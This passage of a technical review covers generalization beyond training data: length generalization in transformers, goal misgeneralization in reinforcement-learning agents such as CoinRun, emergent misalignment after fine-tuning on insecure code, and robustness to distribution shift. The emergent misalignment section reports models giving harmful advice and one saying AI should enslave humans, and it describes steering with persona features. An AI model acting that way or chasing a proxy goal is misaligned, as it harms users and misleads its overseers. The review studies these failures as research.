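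### Counting programs and their exceptions

"Short program" is a loose condition, and failing to find one doesn't prove that none exists. Later work therefore uses C-RASP, a more precisely defined language whose main operation is counting:

C(i) = the number of positions j ≤ i where condition B(j) is true

A C-RASP program can compare running totals of opening and closing parentheses to check whether they are properly nested. Li, Kaufmann and colleagues gave this task to their 270 transformers. No C-RASP program can compute parity.

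*A Formal Framework for Understanding Length Generalization in Transformers* (Huang, Yang and colleagues, 2024) proved a version of the conjecture for an idealized learner. For each length n, the learner chooses a transformer that is correct on all inputs up to length n/2 and is nearly as simple as possible by a particular measure. If the task has a suitable solution for all lengths, as tasks with C-RASP programs do, then for large enough n the chosen transformer is also correct up to length n. Ordinary training doesn't search for the simplest transformer, but the theory still predicted success and failure well in experiments.

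*Algebraic Decomposition Theory for Transformer Length Generalization* (Yang, Veseli and colleagues, 2026) gives an efficient way to test whether a given *regular language*, a set of strings that a machine with a fixed number of states can recognize, has a C-RASP program. The test can separate tasks that look almost the same, such as recognizing strings built from "ab" and "bbaa" and recognizing strings built from "ab" and "aabb". Transformers trained on strings of up to 50 symbols had sharply different results on these two languages when tested on strings of up to 150.

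Counting shows why the languages differ. In the language with "bbaa", the number of a's so far minus the number of b's is negative only inside that piece, where it equals −1 twice and −2 once. A program can therefore detect a faulty piece by comparing how often each value has occurred. In the language with "aabb", both pieces pass through +1, so the "ab" pieces add to the count of that value and make faulty pieces harder to detect.

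C-RASP also has exceptions. It correctly predicted 13 of 16 results in length tests by Altabaa and colleagues, the best score of the seven theories they compared. Two of its errors were on parentheses with limited nesting, where a counting program exists but the networks did not generalize reliably. The third was on *induction*, which means finding an earlier copy of the current token and giving the token that followed it. Altabaa and colleagues proved that induction has no C-RASP program, because counting gives every matching position equal weight and can't pick one out by its content. Yet networks generalized on it with 5 of the 27 combinations. This result contradicts C-RASP's prediction but not the original conjecture, because Zhou and colleagues had written a RASP-L program for induction.

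Training also won't necessarily find a program that exists. *How Far Can Transformers Reason?* (2024) argues that a large transformer with random starting weights mixes many computations together, so a task can be hard to learn even if a short program solves it. *Exact-Solution Volume and Length Generalization in Transformers* (2026) calculates the share of a one-layer transformer's possible weight settings that solve a task exactly at length n. For finding the most frequent of two symbols, the share shrinks in proportion to 1/(n log n). For looking up the symbol at a given position, it shrinks as 1/n³, so doubling the length makes suitable weights eight times rarer. For parity, it is zero. The tasks have the same order of difficulty in length tests. A redesigned network whose share shrinks more slowly reached 85% accuracy on the lookup task at ten times the training length, compared with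 60% for the original.

### How long is long enough?

The idealized guarantee applies once training inputs are long enough, but it doesn't specify how long. *Length Generalization Bounds for Transformers* (Yang, Bergsträßer and colleagues, 2026) describes a finding by Nogueira and colleagues that transformers trained to add 15-digit numbers could not add 20-digit ones, whether they had 50 million parameters or 3 billion. Transformers trained on 30 digits could generalize to 60.

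For a training length N to be safe, any two programs up to a certain size that agree on every string up to length N must also agree on all longer strings. Such a length always exists, because there are only finitely many programs of a given size. But Yang, Bergsträßer and colleagues proved that no algorithm can calculate a safe length for C-RASP programs in general, even those with only two levels of counting.

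Their proof turns any polynomial equation in whole numbers into a C-RASP program that accepts a string only if it represents a solution. To represent x · y = z, for instance, the string contains repeated blocks of equal length, which the program checks by counting. If the safe length were computable, an algorithm could determine whether any such equation has a solution by trying every string up to that length. Mathematicians have known since 1970 that no such algorithm exists.

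A computable bound does exist for transformers that round every calculation, including those inside attention, to a fixed number of bits, but it grows exponentially with the size of the network. For example, a network with 20 bits of precision can represent the rule "accept if there are at least 2²⁰ a's". On strings shorter than about a million symbols, this rule gives the same outputs as rejecting everything. *Length Generalization for Transformers via Compression* (2026) obtains a smaller, polynomial bound by measuring strings in a compressed form that shortens repetitions.

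### A few long strings or many short ones

Training on more strings can't fully make up for training on strings that are too short. Henry, Rizvi-Martel and Hahn (2026), in *Quantitative Generalization Bounds for Multi-Layer Transformers*, studied the number and length of training strings together for transformers with fixed precision and no position encoding. They describe the difference between a trained network and the intended function as a machine that changes state as it reads a string and never returns to a state it has left. If the training strings are too short for the machine to reach its final states, some disagreements between the network and the function can't appear in training.

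Suppose the longest route has 10 steps and each random symbol has a 50% chance of moving the machine forward. Strings of fewer than 10 symbols can't complete the route, however many strings there are. A string of 10 symbols completes it once in 1,024 times, and a string of 20 does so 59% of the time, so doubling the length makes informative strings about 600 times as common. Beyond 20 symbols, extra length helps much less, and adding strings becomes more useful.

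Experiments with ordinary training showed the same pattern. In one task, a network had to detect whether a string contained every letter of an alphabet. With the same total number of training tokens, training on a few long strings could give higher accuracy than training on many short ones when the test strings were five times longer than those in training. More complicated target rules required more training strings and longer ones, while the size of the trained network mattered little. The theory doesn't give realistic numbers for particular tasks, because its constants are very large.

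### Running the same layers again

An ordinary transformer has a fixed number of layers, but a longer problem may need more steps. A *looped transformer* applies the same block of layers repeatedly, so it can run more loops on longer inputs without adding parameters. In *Looped Transformers for Length Generalization* (2024), matching the number of loops to the problem led to better generalization than other methods on copying, parity and addition.

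Running a looped transformer for more loops doesn't always improve its answers. In *Learning to Extrapolate in Depth with Looped Transformers*, Yang, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained a simplified looped transformer to decide which points in a graph are connected. After training with three loops on paths of four points, it correctly handled paths of 16 points with six loops, but not with fewer or more.

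Each loop triples the distance over which information about connections travels. In their analysis, training also gives the network a constant γ, usually slightly below 1. After t loops, the part of the output that separates connected from unconnected points has been multiplied by

γ^((3ᵗ − 1)/2)

The rest of the output is a uniform average that treats all points as connected. If γ is 0.999, the factor is 0.99 after three loops, 0.69 after six and 0.04 after eight. The model needs enough loops to detect connections between distant points, but too many make it treat unconnected points as connected.

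Training settles on a γ below 1 because three loops do not fully spread the information, and mixing in some of the average reduces the remaining error. This bias has little effect at the trained depth but becomes apparent with extra loops. Training with more loops brings γ closer to 1 and widens the useful range. As with the graph networks that find shortest paths, the network learned only the step to repeat, because the designers had built in the repetition.

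### The same accuracy with different algorithms

Internal analysis can sometimes explain a failure on longer inputs. In *Seeing to Generalize*, Buzeta, del Rio and colleagues (2026) trained a small transformer to match colours, shapes and labels in lists of up to eight objects. For instance, if the circle is red and is item A, the answer to "red" is item A. The network was 100% accurate on lists of the lengths it was trained on, but only 37.2% accurate on longer ones.

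To find out how the network made the match, the researchers copied internal values from one example into another, choosing pairs for which matching by position and matching by content would give different answers. The network relied almost entirely on position. They next trained it on pictures of the objects, where order is a less reliable clue, and then on a mixture of pictures and text. Its accuracy on longer text lists rose to 69.5%, and it now matched mainly by content.

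Two algorithms can also give the same output on every possible input, so no test on longer inputs could tell them apart. *Modular addition* works like adding hours on a clock, so with a modulus of 12, 9 + 5 = 2. Zhong, Liu and colleagues found two algorithms in networks that performed modular addition perfectly with a larger modulus (*The Clock and the Pizza*, 2023). Both algorithms represent the numbers as points around a circle.

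The Clock algorithm adds the two angles. This requires multiplying values that come from the two inputs, because

cos(α + β) = cos α · cos β − sin α · sin β

The Pizza algorithm takes the point halfway between the two numbers. On a clock face, the midpoint of 1 and 3 lies towards 2, and that of 7 and 9 lies towards 8. Both sums equal 4 on the clock, so the answer 4 corresponds to a line through the centre, like a cut through a pizza. The method works poorly when the numbers are on opposite sides. The midpoints of 3 and 9 and of 5 and 11 are both at the centre, although the sums are 0 and 4. Networks compensate by using several circles with the numbers in different arrangements.

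Zhong and colleagues told the algorithms apart in two ways. First, a Pizza network's score for the right answer depends on how far apart the two numbers are, because the midpoint of two distant points is near the centre, while a Clock network's score depends much less on that distance. Second, they measured how the scores respond to small changes in the internal representation of each number. Changing either number's representation has nearly the same effect in a Pizza network, because only the average of the two representations matters, but the effects differ in a Clock network. Networks with ordinary attention tended to learn the Clock, and those with attention fixed at equal weights tended to learn the Pizza.

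Correct answers on every input would therefore show what a network computes but not how. The method could still matter if someone later changed the network or trained it on another task.

### New combinations of familiar words

Test inputs can go beyond the training examples by being longer or by combining familiar parts in new ways. Lake and Baroni tested both in *Generalization without Systematicity* (2018) with SCAN, a set of about 20,000 simple commands that a network has to translate into actions. For example, "jump twice" becomes JUMP JUMP.

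Recurrent networks, an older type that reads one token at a time, were over 99% accurate on new commands when the researchers split the commands randomly between training and testing. In another test, training included "jump" only by itself, but other verbs in many combinations, such as "walk twice". The networks then answered only about 1% of new commands with "jump" correctly. They also did badly when test commands needed longer action sequences than any in training. The random split had hidden these failures because almost every test command closely resembled commands in training.

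Later models overcame much of this. In *Human-like systematic generalization through a meta-learning neural network* (2023), Lake and Baroni trained a transformer on many small tasks in which the meanings of words kept changing. Its error rate was below 1% on the "jump" test, but it still failed completely on longer action sequences. So the model learned to combine words in new ways, but didn't learn a method that worked for any length.

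In *Least-to-Most Prompting Enables Complex Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Denny Zhou, Schärli and colleagues (2022) prompted a version of GPT-3 with 14 worked examples that broke commands into smaller parts. The model was at least 99% accurate on every division of SCAN, including the one by length, compared with 16% when the prompt asked for step-by-step reasoning without this breakdown. However, the prompt supplied part of the method. SCAN had also been public for years, so the model may have seen it in training.

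### Longer puzzles and large language models

As with CLIP, outsiders usually can't inspect a large language model's training data, so they can't tell whether a ten-step puzzle is new to the model or appeared on thousands of web pages. A model can solve the puzzle from memory, and it can also fail for reasons other than not having learned the algorithm.

A low score on longer inputs could come from rare errors in applying a correct method. In the Tower of Hanoi, for example, the player moves a stack of n disks between three pegs, one disk at a time, and never puts a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution has 2ⁿ − 1 moves, or 1,023 for ten disks. A model that gets each move right 99.9% of the time would complete all 1,023 without an error only 36% of the time.

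This problem was central to a dispute in 2025. In *The Illusion of Thinking*, Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple used the Tower of Hanoi and three other puzzles to test models that write out their reasoning. Accuracy fell to zero on puzzles above a certain size, even when the prompt included the algorithm. The researchers took this as evidence that the models lacked general problem-solving ability.

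Lawsen replied in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* that full lists of moves could exceed the models' output limits, and that some of the river-crossing puzzles had no solution. Models did much better on large Tower of Hanoi puzzles when asked for a program that generates the moves. Later that year, Dellibarda Varela and colleagues repeated the tests in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*. When they used only solvable river crossings, a model solved puzzles with more than 100 pairs of travellers. On the Tower of Hanoi, models still had trouble at around eight disks, even when they gave the moves in stages, so output limits did not explain all the failures.

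Altabaa and colleagues' results from October 2026 show how much test conditions matter. Without written reasoning, five large language models failed on longer versions of most tasks. These included finding which of two symbols is more common and looking up an item by its position. Small transformers had learned both of those tasks from scratch, so the failures on them can't be due to a general limit of transformers. With reasoning, GPT-5 solved most of the tasks at the largest size tested, 128.

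The exceptions were binary addition, one task that combined three lookups, and nested parentheses. The researchers think the answer format probably caused the poor result on parentheses, since the model had to list every symbol that could come next at each position. GPT-5 was released in August 2025, so newer models may do better.

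## Goals and dispositions outside the training tasks

Tests on unfamiliar inputs can show what a system tends to do, as well as whether its answers are right. A video game agent may still play skillfully on a new level but go to the wrong place. A language model may answer an unfamiliar question fluently but recommend something cruel.

### The coin at the end of the level

In reinforcement learning, an agent acts in an environment, and training makes the actions that led to reward more likely. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents on CoinRun, a game in which a character starts at the left and must get past obstacles and enemies to reach a coin. The only reward was 10 points for reaching the coin. In training, the coin was always at the right end of the level, next to a wall.

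When the researchers put the coin elsewhere, the agent still dodged obstacles and enemies but generally ran past the coin to the end of the level. They call this *goal misgeneralization*, meaning that the agent's skill carries over to the new levels but it pursues a goal other than the one training rewarded. An agent that got stuck or ran into an enemy would show a failure of capability instead.

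In every training level, getting the coin and reaching the end led to the same place and earned the same 10 points, so the reward could not distinguish between the two goals. Inductive bias therefore determined which one the agent followed. Langosco and colleagues suggest that moving right was easier to learn.

The share of coins collected is a poor measure of this failure, since an agent can hit a coin by accident on its way. In *CoinRun* (2023), an agent trained in the same way got the moved coin in 59.13% of levels, compared with 55.50% for a baseline agent. The small difference may only reflect skill at avoiding monsters and lava.

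### How many levels must separate the goals

Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, analysed what happens when the goals do conflict in a few training levels. If total reward on a level is between 0 and 1 and the goals conflict in a fraction α of levels, an agent that pursues the wrong goal loses at most α on average, or a thousandth of the maximum reward when α = 0.001. Training that stops within ε of the best possible average reward can therefore produce such an agent if α is no larger than ε.

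Their remedy is to train on the levels where the agent has the most *regret*:

regret = best possible reward on the level − the agent's reward

An agent that ignores the coin has high regret on levels where the coin has moved, so a program that searches for high-regret levels will find them. Training on those levels optimizes for the worst case instead of the average, as distributionally robust optimization does. Abdel Sadek and colleagues proved that an ideal version of this method prevents goal misgeneralization if training can include the relevant levels and the reward is correct on them. In their maze experiments, existing methods of this kind were more robust than ordinary training but sometimes still failed.

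The analysis shows only that rare levels may not be enough. In CoinRun, Langosco and colleagues greatly reduced the problem by placing the coin at random in 2% of training levels. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports that spreading coins over the last 20% of each level taught agents to collect them anywhere. But in a maze game where a mouse looks for cheese, Langosco and colleagues' agents kept relying on location until the cheese had appeared across quite a large region.

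### From behaviour to a goal inside the network

The agent's running past the coin rules out the goal "always go to the coin", but it fits several others, such as moving right or reaching the wall at the end. Langosco and colleagues tested these two by making the wall permeable. The agent ran through it in all 114 cases, which supports "move right". Yet the critic, the part of the training system that estimates future reward, gave its highest values just before the wall, and a visible coin made no clear difference to them. The critic had therefore learned a different substitute for the coin than the part that chooses the agent's actions.

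Sometimes the training data doesn't determine which choice is right. Langosco and colleagues trained another agent to reach a yellow diagonal line, then gave it a choice between a yellow gem and a red line. It chose the gem 89% of the time, so it had generalized by colour rather than shape.

Their formal definition of goal misgeneralization also rests on behaviour. It compares the probability of the agent's path if the agent is pursuing some goal with the probability if it is following a fixed rule without one. Goal misgeneralization occurs when the first is higher and the reward is low. The result depends on which goals the researcher considers plausible beforehand, and *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) points out that the definition doesn't specify what counts as low reward. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (2024) uses another behavioural test, based on whether the agent would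 act differently if it were certain to get the coin anyway. The standard CoinRun agent would not, so by this test it did not intend to get the coin.

In *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023) examined the internal workings of one of the maze agents. During training, the cheese was always within a 5 × 5 area in the top right corner. They tested the agent on about 5,000 mazes in which it had to choose between the cheese and that corner. It reached the cheese in about 71% of them, and three measures of distance predicted its choice with 82.4% accuracy.

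In a layer halfway through the network, 11 of the 128 grids of values tracked the position of the cheese. Mini and colleagues replaced the values in these grids with values from another maze. When the cheese was in a different place in that maze, the agent's most likely move at the fork changed in 40% of cases, compared with 11% when it was in the same place. Changing one of the layer's 32,768 values often sent the agent towards a spot the researchers had chosen.

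An agent that runs past the cheese may therefore still represent the cheese's location, much as the Waterbirds networks encoded the information needed to recognize birds they misclassified. The agent's goal depends on the maze, so "it learned to go to the corner" describes only some of its behaviour.

### From insecure code to harmful advice

Fine-tuning a language model on one task can also change its behavior on unrelated ones. In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Betley, Tan and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, on 6,000 requests for help with Python code, each paired with an answer that contained a security flaw and no warning. The model then gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to code, an effect Betley and colleagues called *emergent misalignment*. Quanta Magazine's *The AI Was Fed Sloppy Code. It Turned Into Something Evil* (2025) reports, for example, that when a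 researcher asked for three philosophical thoughts, the model replied that AI should enslave humans and rule the world.

Their controls help narrow down the cause. Training on the same requests with secure code produced no misalignment, according to The Decoder's *Training AI on bad code makes it admire Hitler*, and training on only 500 distinct insecure examples produced little. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) adds that the effect did not arise when users asked for insecure code for educational purposes. Fine-tuning on code, even flawed code, is therefore not enough to cause misalignment, because the effect also depends on what the request implies about the answer.

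The usual test for emergent misalignment has eight open-ended questions. Another language model scores each answer from 0 to 100 for alignment and coherence, and an answer counts as misaligned if it scores below 30 for alignment and above 50 for coherence. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, used this test on four open models fine-tuned on subtly harmful medical, legal or security advice. Between 17% and 35% of answers were misaligned, compared with at most 0.4% after fine-tuning on good advice in the same fields.

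### A character the model already knew

Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, propose that a model learns many characters, including villains, from its original training text. They suggest that fine-tuning on bad answers strengthens a character likely to give such answers, so the model also shows that character's other habits.

To test this, they used a sparse autoencoder to find features inside GPT-4o that became more active after fine-tuning on bad advice. They then added or subtracted each feature's direction from the model's internal activations, a technique called *steering*. The most influential feature responds to quotations from morally questionable characters. Adding it made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and subtracting it suppressed misalignment in the fine-tuned versions. Models that write out their reasoning sometimes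 mentioned playing a "bad boy persona".

The effect was also easy to reverse. About 120 examples of secure code almost eliminated the misalignment caused by insecure code, and a similar number of examples of good health advice reduced it to 0.5%. In a later study, *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment*, OpenAI researchers found that bad advice also weakens features linked to the model's usual role as a helpful assistant. Restoring one of these features reduced misalignment to below 1% in all their misaligned models.

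Steering can show that a feature is able to cause misalignment, but not that fine-tuning causes misalignment through that feature. Vetter and colleagues found that steering with one feature raised a model's share of misaligned answers to 62%, compared with 35% from fine-tuning. But only about one in five of the features they selected caused misalignment, and how much fine-tuning had strengthened a feature did not predict its effect in steering.

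*Re-Emergent Misalignment* argues instead that narrow fine-tuning erodes a model's earlier safety training. That can't be the whole explanation, because Wang and colleagues found that narrow fine-tuning produced about as much misalignment in a version of GPT-4o that had never been trained to refuse harmful requests.

### An easier solution than the narrow one

A model trained to give bad financial advice could learn to give bad advice only about money, or about everything. As with the coin, the training data are consistent with both, because every example is about money. Soligo and colleagues found that the broad solution is more efficient and stable than the narrow one. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) starts from this result.

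Zhang and colleagues tried to confine the harmful behavior to financial advice by varying how the learning rate changed during training. They looked for pairs of runs in which one fitted the bad financial advice at least as well as the other but was less harmful elsewhere. With 24 test questions, the largest difference in harmfulness was about 17 points on a 100-point scale. With 200 or more, it was between 1.5 and 4 points, so most of the apparent difference came from testing on so few questions. In most of their experiments, models that fitted the bad examples more closely were also more harmful in general.

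This fits the idea that the broad solution is easier to find, but they varied only the learning schedule, for one model and one dataset. It also doesn't explain why the broad solution is easier to find. This may be because the model already represents a harmful character, in which case this account and the persona account would be parts of the same explanation.

### Harm that follows similarity

In Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, the explanation starts from the data. For each test prompt, they recorded the original model's internal values h and compared them with the average over the training prompts, h̄:

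distance = 1 − cos(h, h̄)

After fine-tuning, prompts closer to the training data got more harmful answers. Across 12 combinations of model and dataset, the average rank correlation between distance and harm was −0.73, compared with −0.07 before fine-tuning. Li and colleagues averaged the scores over groups of up to 20 prompts and reported the layer with the strongest correlation. This makes the relationship look stronger than it is for single prompts, though it appeared in many layers.

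The format of the training data mattered too. Changing examples from advice to code or the reverse, while keeping the content, lowered misalignment rates by 52.5% on average. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) reports a related effect in models trained on a mixture of insecure code and harmless data. These models seemed aligned on the standard questions but gave misaligned answers when the instructions before the question mentioned coding.

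Li and colleagues also told ordinary models to act evil. Harm from these models had no consistent relation to distance, so the researchers conclude that emergent misalignment is not a general evil persona. This comparison may be too strict, because an instruction to be evil applies to every prompt, while fine-tuning could strengthen a character that appears mainly in familiar contexts.

Adding a few random tokens to a question could change how harmful the answer was, but distance hardly predicted these changes.

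Zhang and colleagues found that a model's activations on a question before fine-tuning predicted 20% to 50% of the variation in how harmful its answers became afterward. The fine-tuning data also affected which questions the same model answered harmfully.

### New misalignment or lost ability?

A fine-tuned model may give worse answers because it has become less capable or refuses less often. Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, built a benchmark called EMERGE to separate these changes. It covers eight behaviours, such as deception, discrimination and flattery, with 3,202 test items, and leaves out items from the same field as the fine-tuning data. For each behaviour, it measures

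shift = (rate after − rate before) / (1 − rate before)

A rise from 20% to 60%, for example, is a shift of 0.5. Domingues and colleagues fine-tuned eight models on 13 datasets each. The table shows the changes in ability and refusal for five of the models, in percentage points.

| Model | Average shift | Change in ability | Change in refusal rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral-3-14B | 0.565 | −6.7 | −6.3 |
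| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.306 | −1.7 | −4.1 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 0.217 | −5.9 | +3.8 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 0.079 | +0.3 | +0.9 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 0.001 | +0.2 | 0.0 |

Lost ability may explain part of Ministral's score. It can't explain the general pattern, because Llama became more misaligned than Gemma-3-4B while losing much less ability. Gemma-3-4B also refused more often than before. Fine-tuning on good answers to the same prompts produced almost no shift. Qwen3.8's result may be due to the fine-tuning method, which changed attention in only 16 of the model's 64 layers.

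Scores on the eight standard questions measure the overall amount of misalignment fairly well, but not what kind it is. Among pairs of fine-tuned models with identical scores, 68% differed by more than 0.2 on at least one behaviour. Models trained on insecure code scored zero on the questions on average, yet shifted towards discrimination by 0.18. Each combination of model and dataset had only one training run, so some differences could come from the random seed.

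### Findings that don't fit together

Studies disagree about whether different datasets cause the same internal change. Soligo and colleagues found that they mostly do, with cosine similarities above 0.8 between the directions they extracted from different misaligned models. Li and colleagues found a similarity of 0.77 between the directions for medical and financial advice, but −0.04 between those for medical advice and insecure code. When they removed the insecure-code direction from a model trained on bad medical advice, misaligned answers rose from 4.5% to 15.3%. Yet Wang and colleagues found that the same persona feature distinguished misaligned from aligned versions of GPT-4o, whether the models were trained on code or advice. The studies used different models and different ways of finding directions, and either difference could explain the conflicting results.

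Studies also disagree about whether fine-tuning on human-written text causes broad misalignment. Vetter and colleagues fine-tuned models on web pages about villains and domination, and the models became incoherent rather than coherently misaligned. Fine-tuning on question-and-answer pairs that a language model wrote from the same pages did produce misalignment, in up to 11% of the models' answers. But Zhang and colleagues produced broad misalignment with human-written chemistry answers from Stack Overflow. The lowest-rated answers had the larger effect, but even the highest-rated ones had some. The effect of the highest-rated answers is easier to explain as erosion of earlier training than as the model adopting a villainous character.

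Domingues and colleagues point out that the evidence for each explanation comes from different models, data and training methods, so existing results can't show which explanation is right. The explanations also overlap, since a persona feature could be more active on prompts that resemble the training data. To separate them, researchers could fine-tune the same models on the same content in several formats, then check whether persona features or distance from the training data better predicts which questions get harmful answers.

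## Whether robustness to one kind of shift carries over to another

A network that recognized cows by the same features people use should still recognize them despite small pixel changes, new cameras or unusual backgrounds. If failures on all of these had one cause, such as reliance on the wrong features, one test could replace the others, and fixing one weakness would help with the rest.

In theory, robustness to one kind of shift carries over to another in limited cases. Suppose a shift moves every image by at most ε and leaves its label correct. By definition, a network with a true robust accuracy of 70% at ε will be at least 70% accurate after the shift. *On the Adversarial Robustness of Out-of-distribution Generalization Models* (Zou and Liu, 2023) describes a related result for new distributions within a limited Wasserstein distance, which is consistent with the link between adversarial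 training and distributionally robust optimization (DRO).

A new hospital or background usually changes an image by far more than ε, and a robustness guarantee for changes up to ε doesn't cover that. There is also some reason to expect robustness to attacks and to natural shifts to differ, because unfamiliar kinds of image tend to weaken a network's internal features, while a one-step attack on a digit classifier strengthened them.

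### Two ways to sort sixteen numbers

In one small, well-understood case, failures on rare inputs and failures on longer inputs occur together. Gatmiry, Henry and colleagues (2026), in *Transformers Learn Two Competing Sorting Algorithms, and Only One Length-Generalizes*, trained transformers to sort 16 different whole numbers drawn at random from a range such as 1 to 256. At each step, the network must find the smallest number in the list that is larger than the one it just wrote. The networks had two layers, one attention head per layer and no position encoding, though in principle a single layer is enough for this task.

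All the networks learned to sort random lists of 16 perfectly. The researchers then removed the second attention layer from each one. Some still sorted perfectly, while others got almost every list wrong. Gatmiry and colleagues call a network *single-stage* if it works without that layer and *two-stage* if it doesn't.

Two-stage networks remained almost perfect on longer lists, where single-stage networks failed. Single-stage networks also failed on shuffled runs of consecutive integers, such as 101 to 116, even when the lists were the length used in training. Two-stage networks sorted these correctly.

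Gatmiry and colleagues call such lists of consecutive numbers adversarial examples, although they were not made by slightly altering lists that the network got right. The training distribution can produce these lists, but a random draw of 16 numbers from 256 gives a consecutive run only about twice in 10²³ attempts.

### How a rare failure becomes a common one

The link between the two failures is the gap between neighbouring numbers in the sorted list. For K different numbers from 1 to N, the average gap is (N + 1)/(K + 1), and the expected share of gaps equal to 1 is K/N. With N = 256, this gives:

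| Numbers in the list | Average gap | Share of gaps equal to 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 15.1 | 6% |
| 64 | 4.0 | 25% |
| 128 | 2.0 | 50% |
| 256 | 1.0 | 100% |

A list of 16 has about one such gap on average, so a network can do very well in training without being able to sort crowded lists, which become normal as lists get longer.

The same reasoning applies to any shift that changes how common different types of input are:

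error rate = Σ (share of inputs of type t) × (error rate on type t)

Suppose a network fails on every crowded list and no others. If crowded lists make up one in a million lists at the training length and half of all lists at a greater length, the network's error rate rises from 0.0001% to 50%, although the network hasn't changed.

Results from training on longer lists support this explanation. Single-stage networks trained on lists of 32 correctly placed 89% of the numbers in fully consecutive lists, and those trained on lists of 64 placed all of them correctly. But longer training lists contain fewer large gaps, and the largest gap the networks could handle shrank as the training length grew.

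### What the two attention layers do

Gatmiry and colleagues studied how two-stage networks handle small gaps, using 23 such networks trained on lists of 32 numbers. They forced one attention layer at a time to focus on a wrong number and counted how often the network then wrote that number. When they intervened on the first layer, they changed only the signal that bypasses the second layer.

When the gap between the current number and the correct next one was at least 20, redirecting the first layer almost never changed the answer, but redirecting the second nearly always did. When the gap was only 1, redirecting either layer could change the answer, though the networks varied widely. Most two-stage networks could also handle gaps of 1 after the researchers removed the second attention layer. The networks therefore depend heavily on the first layer for small gaps and mainly on the second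 for large ones.

The second layer also depends on the first. When the researchers moved the first layer's attention to a higher number, the second layer's attention usually moved up too, but rarely past that number. The first layer seems to set an upper limit, which leaves the second with fewer numbers to search. In lists eight times as long as those used in training, the first layer of two-stage networks gave substantial attention to about 3 numbers at a time, compared with about 9 in single-stage networks.

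The starting weights determine which solution a network learns. When both layers started with weights of the same typical size, 0.01, 26% of networks became two-stage. All of them did when the second layer's weights started larger, at 0.013, and none did when the first layer's started larger, at 0.012. Gatmiry and colleagues suggest that the layer with larger starting weights learns sooner, so a first layer with larger weights may solve the task before the second becomes useful.

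Single-stage solutions are linked to failure on longer lists only in networks with one head per layer. With two heads per layer, both single-stage networks and networks with only one layer sorted longer lists successfully. The number of layers in use therefore does not cause the failure.

### The opposite result for finding a minimum

Gatmiry and colleagues also trained two-layer networks to find the smallest of 16 numbers between 1 and 4,096, with repeats allowed. Again, some networks used the second attention layer and others did not, but this time the single-stage networks did better on longer lists.

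Two-stage networks failed when many numbers were close to the minimum, which is rare in short lists and common in long ones. Single-stage networks handled those lists better but had more trouble with repeated numbers. Repeats may be difficult because their attention weights add up. If the minimum has an attention score of a₁ and each of n copies of the next number has a score of a₂, the minimum gets more weight than all the copies together only if

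a₁ − a₂ > ln n

With 100 copies, the difference must be more than 4.6.

These results count against a general rule that simpler solutions generalize better. On longer lists, the simpler solution did worse at sorting but better at finding a minimum. In each task, the solution that failed was the one whose weak point came up more often as the lists got longer.

### Random noise and nearby errors

For images, there is a similar connection between errors under random noise and adversarial examples. Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, begin with a linear classifier and an image at distance d from its decision boundary. Adding normally distributed noise with standard deviation σ to every pixel value moves the image towards or away from the boundary by an amount that also has standard deviation σ. If μ is the share of noisy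 copies that the classifier gets wrong, then

d = −σ · Φ⁻¹(μ)

With noise of σ = 0.1 and an error rate of μ = 1%, d is 0.23. A typical noisy copy of a CIFAR-10 image is about 5.5 (0.1 × √3,072) away from the original. An error rate of only 1% on such copies therefore implies that there is an error more than 20 times closer to the original.

Neural networks aren't linear, so Ford and colleagues tested the formula on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet classifiers. For each image, they found the noise level that produced a 1% error rate and used PGD to search for the nearest error. Most results were close to the linear prediction. The largest deviation came from an adversarially trained network, whose nearest known errors were farther away than predicted. Networks fail often enough in noise that adversarial examples are unsurprising and don't require an oddly shaped decision boundary.

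Part of this connection follows from a theorem. If any classifier has an error rate μ below one half on copies of a photograph with added Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ, at least half of those copies are within a distance of −σ · Φ⁻¹(μ) of an error, where Φ is the standard normal cumulative distribution function. The theorem doesn't guarantee an error near the original photograph.

If errors on noisy images and adversarial errors are related, training against one should help with the other. Training on noisy images moderately improved adversarial robustness. In the artificial task of *When adversarial examples are excusable*, this training reduced adversarial errors about as much as confining attacks to the data manifold did. Ford and colleagues also tested how well noise training and adversarial training protect CIFAR-10 classifiers against other kinds of image corruption.

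| Damage | Ordinary training | Adversarial training | Training with noise (σ = 0.1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of all types | 76.3% | 80.9% | 81.2% |
| Grainy "shot" noise | 59.3% | 82.8% | 91.8% |
| Blur as if through textured glass | 51.1% | 80.2% | 79.6% |
| Fog | 90.4% | 72.7% | 71.5% |
| Altered contrast | 92.2% | 77.0% | 58.9% |

Large losses on fog and contrast are not visible in the average. Both corruptions can shrink the differences between pixels, so a network trained to ignore small differences may lose information it needs, but the experiment did not test this explanation.

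Adversarial training usually helps with noise, but an adversarially trained MNIST network had 78.2% accuracy under strong random noise, compared with 96.9% for an ordinary network. It had apparently learned to treat each pixel as either black or white, which removes small changes but not large ones. A network can therefore become robust to changes within the size limit used in training by a method that doesn't work for larger ones.

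### Adversarial training and new photographs

The connection is weaker for new photographs, such as those in ImageNetV2. In Taori and colleagues' study of 204 models, robustness to attacks was almost unrelated to effective robustness on that dataset.

Adversarial training can make a network depend more on shortcut features. *Explicit Tradeoffs between Adversarial and Natural Distributional Robustness* (Moayeri, Banihashem and Feizi, 2022) explains this with linear models. Suppose one feature describes an animal and another its background, and both predict the label equally well in training. A model can give the animal feature a weight of 1, or give each feature a weight of 0.5.

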